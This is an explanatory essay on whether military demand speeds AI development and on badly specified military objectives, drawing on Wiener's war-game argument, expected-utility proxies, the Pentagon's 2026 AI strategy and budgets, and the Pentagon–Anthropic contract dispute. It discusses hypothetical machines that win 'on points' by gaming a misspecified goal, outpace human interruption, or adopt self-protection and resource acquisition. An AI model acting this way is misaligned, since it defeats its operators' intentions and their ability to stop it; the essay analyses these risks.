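# Military demand for AI and the danger of badly specified military goals

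## What is the worry about military goals and AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort satellite pictures, schedule repairs, propose targets and steer weapons. One worry about this dates from 1960 and has two steps. First, armed forces want AI that is faster, more autonomous and more general than their rivals', and they want it soon, so their demand may push developers to build it faster than they can do so carefully. Second, a machine with a military goal will pursue the goal its designers wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. An officer ordered to hold a town understands without being told that the town should still be standing afterwards. A machine that maximises a score for territory will not take this into account unless the score also includes the condition of the town.

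The worry is easier to judge as five separate claims:

1. Armed forces want capable AI, and want it quickly.
2. Their demand makes AI more capable sooner, or leaves less time to prepare for it.
3. The results a military wants are hard to write down in a form a machine can pursue.
4. Capable systems pursue the written version.
5. The difference between the written version and the intended one can do grave harm.

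The claim that armed forces want AI is the least contested of these. In June 2026 President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). At the end of September Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the command is meant to deal with a buying system that cannot keep up with the technology. On 2 December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were already working to near-term deadlines for the command.

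The other claims need their own evidence, and any of them could be false while the rest are true. If commercial customers would have paid for the same advances anyway, military demand adds little, though the systems that armed forces buy could still pursue a badly written goal. If designers learn to write military goals well, a race produces fast machines that do what commanders meant, which is a different problem. The gap between a goal and the intention behind it may also turn out to be small, or people may catch it in time. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all of them together only about a 33% chance. But the last three claims alone support a smaller worry, even if military demand never sped up AI development.

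### Wiener's machine for push-button war

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) traces the field to Wiener's wartime work on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. By 1960 Wiener was thinking about machines that learn, and his best example was an IBM program that played checkers.

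Wiener (1960), in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how a game-playing program that learns works. It gives numerical weights to things like pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, adds them up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. It then reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that designers of learning machines stop understanding how the machine reaches its conclusions, and may understand it again only after the machine has finished.

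Wiener thought it quite likely that machines of this kind would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not be trained on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons change too fast for the lessons to stay useful. Its makers would have to train it on war games, as staff colleges train officers. A war game needs rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine will more than likely find a policy that achieves "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

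The argument applies even when the machine works properly, learns the game well and wins. A better learner could make matters worse because it can search more policies, which gives it more chances to find one that scores well for reasons the game's designers never considered.

In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener again warned that a machine programmed to win a war will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer includes survival in the definition of victory. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. He was also suspicious of whoever would write the rules. Nobody had ever fought a war with atomic weapons on both sides, so the damage figures in any war game would be guesses. Low guesses looked patriotic, and they suited generals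 who needed wars to remain fightable and companies that sold missiles. On this account, the customer's wishes can influence how the machine scores outcomes, which links military demand to bad goals more directly than haste alone does.

Wiener did not think an off switch was enough to avert a disaster, because people also need to know when to use it. If a machine takes in data and acts on it faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late that they should have stopped it. He compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

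This worry fits a nuclear launch, which is quick and irrevocable. It applies much less to a program that plans truck convoys, since people can notice a bad plan and fix it the next day. Wiener also had no case of a military machine going wrong in the way he described. He relied on a checkers program, some folk tales and an argument, which were not enough to support his forecast of "more than likely". They better support the conditional claim that skill at winning is no protection if the rules for victory are wrong and nobody can step in.

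Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

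Samuel's reply works against the idea of a machine that turns on its makers out of a will of its own, but it doesn't address the war game. In that example, the machine follows its rules exactly, and a policy that sacrifices the country for points is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention. Samuel and Wiener were closer than their tone suggests. In the same 1981 comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's claim, from an earlier paper, that the danger of machines is that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". They differed over how much damage a human mistake can do once a fast machine carries it out.

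### Objectives, utilities and rewards

Half a century after Wiener, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) that military and economic competition is driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. He argued that unless people design these systems very carefully, they will tend to adopt harmful instrumental goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

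The theory needs some exact terms. An *objective* is whatever people build or tell a system to achieve, in any form: an order in plain English, a list of targets, a formula. A *utility function* is one precise form of objective, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that a system can prefer the higher one. Actions rarely have certain results, so the system compares *expected utilities*. For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, and adds up the products:

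EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, illustrated the idea with Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. The goal "prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is insufficient for its control software, which has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of preventing it. Interceptions can fail, each one takes two interceptors at $50,000 apiece, and many of the incoming rockets are cheap, inaccurate and headed for empty fields.

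Suppose, with invented figures for everything but the interceptors, that a hit on a building costs $2 million and that nine interceptions in ten succeed. Counting losses as negative utility, two rockets come out like this:

| Chance of hitting a building | Expected utility if ignored | Expected utility if intercepted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$20,000 | −$102,000 | Ignore |
| 50% | −$1,000,000 | −$200,000 | Intercept |

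Intercepting the second rocket costs $100,000 for certain. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the interception fails, and the rocket then has a one-in-two chance of causing a $2 million loss, which adds an expected $100,000. Interception breaks even when a rocket has about a 5.6% chance of hitting a building.

Now suppose that fruit pickers are working in the field, which the designers valued at zero. The software's calculation doesn't change, so it lets the rocket through, which is the correct decision under the objective it was given. This is *misspecification*, a gap between the objective as written and the result the designers want. The repair bill for a building is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers really want, which here is mostly for the people inside to survive.

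This kind of substitution is a risk with any utility function. *Fully Autonomous AI* makes the point with a much grander goal, serving humanity. Before that goal can become a utility function, someone must specify the good of humanity as a measurable quantity. The paper also notes that some branches of AI work differently. Planning software, for example, often represents a goal in symbols instead of as a number to maximise, which is a reason to keep "objective" as the general word.

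A *reward function* is the score used to train a learning system. In the checkers program, the reward was based on wins and losses, and the number of pieces was a proxy for a strong position. A reward function differs from a utility function, which guides choices directly. The reward shapes the system's behavior during training, and the trained system may never calculate it again. So even when a reward matches what people want, training can produce a system whose behavior only happened to score well on the training examples.

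No real system maximises expected utility perfectly. Omohundro estimates that a straightforward calculation takes roughly N × S^N × A^N steps, for N moments of decision, S possible sensor readings and A possible actions. With ten of each, that is 10^21 steps. He argues that designers will get as close as their resources allow, because a system whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes act inconsistently, and in missile defence inconsistency loses lives. This is a sound argument about what designers have reason to want, but how closely the systems they build match this ideal has to be tested.

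### Weapons, advisers and general-purpose models

Wiener imagined a single machine, but armed forces now have many. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system will not always apply to another.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same words, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The Pentagon's definition depends on what the operator does, so a fairly simple weapon can meet it. Israel's Harpy, a drone used to hunt enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably does, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Harpy's objective is very narrow. Wood and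 colleagues argue that the concerns with weapons of such limited autonomy are mostly about reliability. For example, a missile might fail at its objective by mistaking a bus for a tank. This differs from the problem with Wiener's machine, which achieved its objective.

Wiener's argument applies more strongly when a weapon receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. Developers are pursuing this ability especially for air combat. Wood and colleagues add that commanders may come to see the human teamed with such a weapon as a bottleneck. They may then treat human slowness as a reason to remove the human, whereas Wiener saw it as the reason to get the purpose right beforehand.

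*Decision-support systems* propose targets, plans or assessments for people to act on. A much-reported example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces use and which is known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. As Wood and colleagues describe it, the software scores people on their phone and messaging patterns, their social media connections and how often they change address, then ranks them as possible targets. The score is an imperfect proxy for being a threat, since a family fleeing bombardment also changes address often. Lavender cannot fire anything. A person has to act on the ranking, so people can interrupt the process, unlike the machine in Wiener's argument. But they may fail to do so, because people tend to accept what a computer recommends.

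*General-purpose models*, the large models behind chatbots and software agents, are harder to classify. Developers train them for many kinds of customers, and an officer then states the military objective in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a utility function for the mission. The same model might summarise reports and rank targets. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, had a dispute over issues that included Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps.

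Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande take a firmer line in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that software that picks a target and sends a drone to strike it "selects and engages" in the directive's sense, so it should count as an autonomous weapon even though the software itself doesn't fly. The question is still open, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Wiener's button-pushing machine would have been software of this sort, a planner with a broad objective and direct control of the weapons. His argument is strongest for such a machine, and it weakens as the objective narrows or as someone gains the time and knowledge to say no.

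## What are armed forces asking AI developers for?

Wiener's button-pushing planner does not exist yet, so far as anyone has shown, but the Pentagon has asked for some of its parts. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, is the Pentagon's fullest list of demands. It shows what the Pentagon wants, but whether Congress funds the work, companies agree to the terms and soldiers use the result are separate questions, and in 2026 the answers often differed widely.

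### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven projects to set the pace:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.
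- **Ender's Foundry** improves combat simulations, so that US forces can stay ahead of enemies who also have AI.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** is supposed to change deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- **GenAI.mil** gives the leading American models to three million civilian and military staff, at every level of secrecy.
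- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to use AI agents for office work.

Agent Network comes closest to Wiener's machine. Hegseth called it decision support, which leaves room for a person at every step. But carrying out a kill chain is more than giving advice, and the memorandum does not specify how much of the chain an agent may handle alone. Ender's Foundry would build better versions of the war games that Wiener expected such a machine to train on. Project Grant is the hardest to interpret. Deterrence succeeds when an enemy does nothing, so it isn't obvious what its "results" would be or how to count them.

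Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give the project's future users a demonstration. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to rank the whole set by speed and impact. The office also had to measure how fast the lead projects deploy their products and how long their operational cycles take. Which efforts get more money will depend mostly on measures of how much people use a system and of its "mission impact". Commanders who run exercises without a meaningful role for AI may lose resources.

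An official who wants to keep a project going therefore has good reason to release it early and get people to log in. Speed and use are much easier to measure than mission impact, which Hegseth left for the office to define. So the people buying military AI are already working toward proxies for mission impact, before any machine has received a military goal.

Hegseth also wanted officials to remove "blockers" in data sharing, contracting, testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The memorandum ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment".

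Most of these orders apply to the Pentagon's own staff, but some affect developers directly. Developers must supply new models quickly enough for the Pentagon to deploy them within 30 days of public release, which is now a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. They must design modular systems with documented connections, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. They must also accept "any lawful use" of their models. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put that phrase into every contract for AI services.

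Hegseth's memorandum describes a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", in which the military's task is to adopt the newest product before its rivals do. He did not ask for a model more capable than the ones on public sale. The memorandum is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants capable AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that the Pentagon's wishes change how fast AI advances, which depends on money as well as orders.

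### What Congress has paid for

The most quoted figure for military AI in 2026 is the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon set up this office in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

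Some reports give $53.6 billion instead. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* explains the difference. The regular defence budget included $1 billion of the request, and the other $53.6 billion (98%) depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which Congress had not yet written. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, while ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes out of 100.

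The request is also a smaller increase than it looks. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that the Pentagon had already sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across all its offices in fiscal 2026. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the new $53.6 billion as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means moving supplies under attack. The categories don't match exactly, but this looks like a fourfold rise in spending on autonomy and drones, with much of it passing through one small office. A lot of that would pay for airframes, motors and batteries. Hurst said the whole drone and counter-drone request, more than $70 billion, would go to existing systems and technologies.

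Hurst said reconciliation gives the Pentagon more freedom over when to spend the money, and that such funding suits one-time increases and technology that changes quickly. Breaking Defense pointed out that relying on it was also risky, because Republicans could lose a chamber of Congress in the midterm elections.

By early December, the plan to use reconciliation was going badly. On 23 November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for it (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). He expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted. House appropriators had released a bill of about $1 trillion in June (Insinna 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*).

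The Senate committee's draft, released in November, would move nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular budget, but very little of that is for the autonomy group. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the group and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. The senators also spread the group's money across the military services.

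| Stage | Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
|---|---|
| Received in fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027 in the regular budget | $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027 through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | an additional $3 billion |
| Full-year 2027 money enacted by early December 2026 | none |

Even if the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular budget, the group would get only about 7% of what the Pentagon requested.

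In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators complain that the Pentagon buys innovative technology too slowly. They are not against military autonomy, but they object to one-time money, which they think gives companies too little reason to invest in research and production. The Pentagon had also been slow to use such money, and almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation bill, officials had committed only half of the bill's defence money to purchases and projects.

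At the end of November, Congress had not finished any part of the annual spending process, which includes the draft. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) considered another stopgap the most likely next step. Such a law generally holds spending at existing levels, so the autonomy group would get about $226 million a year. The White House had asked for extra defence money as an exception. Unless Congress agrees to a much larger sum, the Pentagon will not get the $54.6 billion it hoped for.

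### A new command and a renamed office

Hegseth can reorganise without most of that money, but he needs Congress to change the law before the Autonomous Warfare Command he announced in September can become a full combatant command. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets 7 January as the deadline for sending President Trump a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for the start of initial operations. If Congress doesn't act, the officials in charge expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers the Pentagon already has.

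The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. Iron Dome faces the same problem as a defender. The mission doesn't specify how much these systems will decide for themselves, and a remotely piloted drone can also win a cost exchange.

The Pentagon's AI office has a new name, but its work is largely unchanged. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and in November the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence, and the Pentagon has not announced such a system. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier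 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's programs and partnerships continue as before and that existing AI law still applies.

Outsiders can now find out less about who is in charge. The office's website names only its head and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. The armed forces have used Maven much more this year, and the Pentagon's leaders have ordered that it become a permanent program. If Maven produced bad recommendations, outsiders would now find it harder to learn who was responsible for the system.

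### The contracts and the break with Anthropic

Most of the companies that make general-purpose models now sell to the Pentagon. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the AI office worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. The Pentagon can spend less than these ceilings, which total $800 million, about 1.5% of what it later requested for the autonomy group.

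The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to an April court order published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

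Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

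Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. It feared, too, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", a problem close to misspecification. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

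The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected leaders, unlike suppliers, answer to the public for how a war is fought. This is a serious argument, and it would apply equally to a company whose limits were foolish or self-interested. But it assumes that the law already forbids the uses that ought to be forbidden, which Anthropic doubted in the case of surveillance.

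"Veto" was also a strong word for what Anthropic had, because its limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to threats such as spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic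 was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results conflict.

In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's threat to declare the company essential to national security, or with its ongoing talks about using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

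The federal appeals court in Washington heard Anthropic's challenge under a 2018 law on procurement security. At the May hearing, summarised in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic and argued that the Pentagon had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it. According to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because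 weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

The trust argument is generally stronger than Lin's account suggests. A military that replaces its models within 30 days of each release has to rely on its suppliers repeatedly, and it can't fully inspect what they send. This problem applies to every supplier. It would justify testing each new model carefully or preferring companies that set fewer conditions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything, and Lin found no real basis for believing so.

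The designation stands for now. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Undersecretary Emil Michael said, between the two court rulings, that it still applied to the Pentagon and the defence industry. It appears to have the effect MeriTalk described in April, barring Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but letting contractors use it elsewhere and other federal agencies buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November.

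The Pentagon was asking for the right to decide later, without a supplier's permission, whether to let Claude fire weapons. Nobody in this dispute established that it was about to do so. Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If so, a developer's own limits will restrain military use only while the military can't get a similar model elsewhere.

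### What is in use, and what rivals want

There is less public evidence about how armed forces use AI than about their budgets and contracts. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans make the final decisions. This is consistent with decision-support systems like Maven, but the statement leaves out how much time those humans have and how often they reject a recommendation.

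Armed forces in Ukraine want more autonomy in drones because both sides jam radio signals, and a remotely piloted drone that loses its signal usually misses. One solution is for the pilot to choose a target and for software to steer the drone through the last stretch. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the upper end of both ranges, a unit would need a quarter as many drones for the same number of hits. Bondar also found that Ukraine's systems were still only partly autonomous, with people making the important decisions.

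Russia has the same problem and has tried similar solutions. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. If that is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and even if the drone can select targets, it may not select them well. Like the Harpy, both countries' drones have narrow objectives, so the main concern is reliability.

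Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 budget, told DefenseScoop that US forces need to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. He said that these weapons now change within weeks, while Pentagon production usually takes years. Some of the hurry in Washington is therefore a response to a real war, and would exist even if nobody believed in a race towards more general AI.

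China's stated aims look more like Hegseth's. The State Council's 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* called for AI to support military command decisions, war simulations and defence equipment. Agent Network and Ender's Foundry serve much the same purposes. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

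These documents are good evidence of what China's leaders want, but outsiders can't rely on them to judge what Chinese units have. China doesn't publish a budget request for autonomous weapons that an outsider could compare with the Pentagon's, and its companies don't challenge the army in open court over contract terms. American planners therefore have to guess how far along China is, and such guesses could easily be wrong. For example, a Chinese analyst who mistook the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for money already spent would overestimate the American program many times over.

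## Does military demand make AI advance faster?

Military demand speeds up AI only if it changes what people build or when they build it. It clearly did from the 1960s to the 1990s, because the Pentagon paid for most American AI research. Private investors now supply far more money than the Pentagon, so it is harder to argue that military demand still speeds up AI, and the answer depends on the kind of AI.

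### When the Pentagon paid for AI

AI began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped organise it. IBM's interest soon declined, though its staff kept working on checkers and chess. An internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

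By then the armed forces were already paying for some of the work. The Air Force funded almost all of Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who thought AI was the key to better command-and-control systems. DARPA provided most of the American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Allen Newell, who helped write Logic Theorist, recalled that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". For the first 10 to 15 years DARPA asked for little in return, and researchers at places like MIT and Stanford could follow problems wherever they led.

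This is strong evidence that the Pentagon made AI advance faster. A leading private backer had lost interest, and the researchers had not expected anyone else to be so generous. But Licklider's office mostly gave scientists money and left them alone, which is very different from ordering a product. The Pentagon did ask for products in DARPA's next big AI program.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

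Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the DARPA program of the same name. DARPA commissioned the history, then withdrew its funding before they had finished. By the agency's own accounts, the program cost $1,000,417,775.68.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer designs and AI software were all ready for big advances, and that together they could produce intelligent machines. The politics were also favourable, because President Reagan was raising defence spending and Japan had alarmed Congress with its Fifth Generation program, a national plan to build computers for AI. Kahn wanted to fund a broad range of research and see what uses emerged. His boss, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for something so vague, so he insisted on three military products with target dates and expected them to drive the research.

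The Navy's product, a set of planning programs called Battle Management, worked. The developers tested it in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, using the same live data the headquarters received. By 1987 it could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*.

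The Air Force wanted the Pilot's Associate to be a "virtual crew member" for fighter pilots. Its developers combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Each system had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so the Lockheed team added a way to infer the pilot's intentions. In a 1988 simulation, the software needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work. The planners had counted on faster computers to close that gap, and computing did improve about as quickly as they had hoped. But the software still couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict where they would lead. The Air Force never fielded it. Two of the officers in charge wrote in 1991 that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

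DARPA intended the third product, a self-driving scout vehicle, for the Army, which had not asked for one and committed no money to its early development. Clinton Kelly, who helped run the project, asked computer vision experts what it could achieve by when, then added about 20% to their answers. They objected, and the two sides compromised. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, passed its early tests. In the first, in 1985, the vehicle followed a road for 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds. But the schedule of public demonstrations grew so tight that the engineers began working mainly on passing the next one. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a parking lot. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

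Carnegie Mellon University was building a cheaper vehicle, the NavLab, for the same program. The NavLab had no annual demonstrations, so its researchers could try accurate but very slow methods and wait for faster computers. Researchers were still using NavLab vehicles when Roland and Shiman published their book.

Strategic Computing never produced the intelligent machines that DARPA had promised. Budget cuts hit it in 1986 and 1987, its managers kept leaving, and nobody could combine the expert systems into a general one. DARPA shifted its focus to computing speed and let the program end quietly on 30 June 1993. The program did greatly improve speech recognition and prove that computers with very many processors could work. It also produced a tool for planning military transport that, by some accounts, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the program had spent on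 AI.

Roland and Shiman conclude that "the program went where the technology allowed it to go". A customer can get a product sooner when the underlying methods are nearly ready, as they were for fleet planning. Demand for a robot scout could not make computer vision work in 1987, and the demonstrations probably slowed the vehicle's engineers. Kahn's approach of funding research broadly looks better in hindsight than Cooper's.

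### Research budgets, contracts and private investors

Military demand could speed up AI progress today in four ways. The Pentagon can pay for research. It can buy products on terms that reward whoever has the newest model. Companies and politicians can cite national security to win computing capacity, lighter regulation and public support. And armed forces can create a market for systems that act without waiting for people.

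Military funding for AI research is now fairly small. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Pentagon requested $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI for fiscal 2021. Most of the military's AI research aimed to give drones and other unmanned vehicles more autonomy, and the researchers expected that many of the projects would never come to fruition. DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget was $4.3 billion across all fields.

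Investors paid about $81 billion for shares in a single AI company, Anthropic, in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

| Money in 2026 | Amount | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sale of shares | about $81 billion | paid |
| Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" request for fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | not enacted |
| DARPA's whole budget for fiscal 2026 | $4.3 billion | enacted |

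The share sale is a minimum for private investment in AI that year, because it counts only one company. The money will probably have to fund several years of work, but even spread over five years it comes to about $16 billion a year, nearly four times DARPA's budget.

The AI Arsenal could narrow the difference. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a plan for secure data centres filled with the latest AI chips, all owned by the government. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request...* reports that the same year's budget request includes $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a line that received nothing in the previous two years and depends entirely on the reconciliation bill. That bill is in trouble, so neither sum is a good guide to what the Pentagon will spend. If the money did arrive,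 most of it would go on chips that already exist. Chipmakers can't expand quickly, so at first the Pentagon might take chips that commercial developers would have used. Over several years, a customer that large would give chipmakers a reason to build more factories.

Contracts for AI models are smaller still. The four agreements of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 1% of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of public release rewards companies that release often, but a developer is unlikely to change its release schedule for contracts of this size when it already competes for a much larger civilian market.

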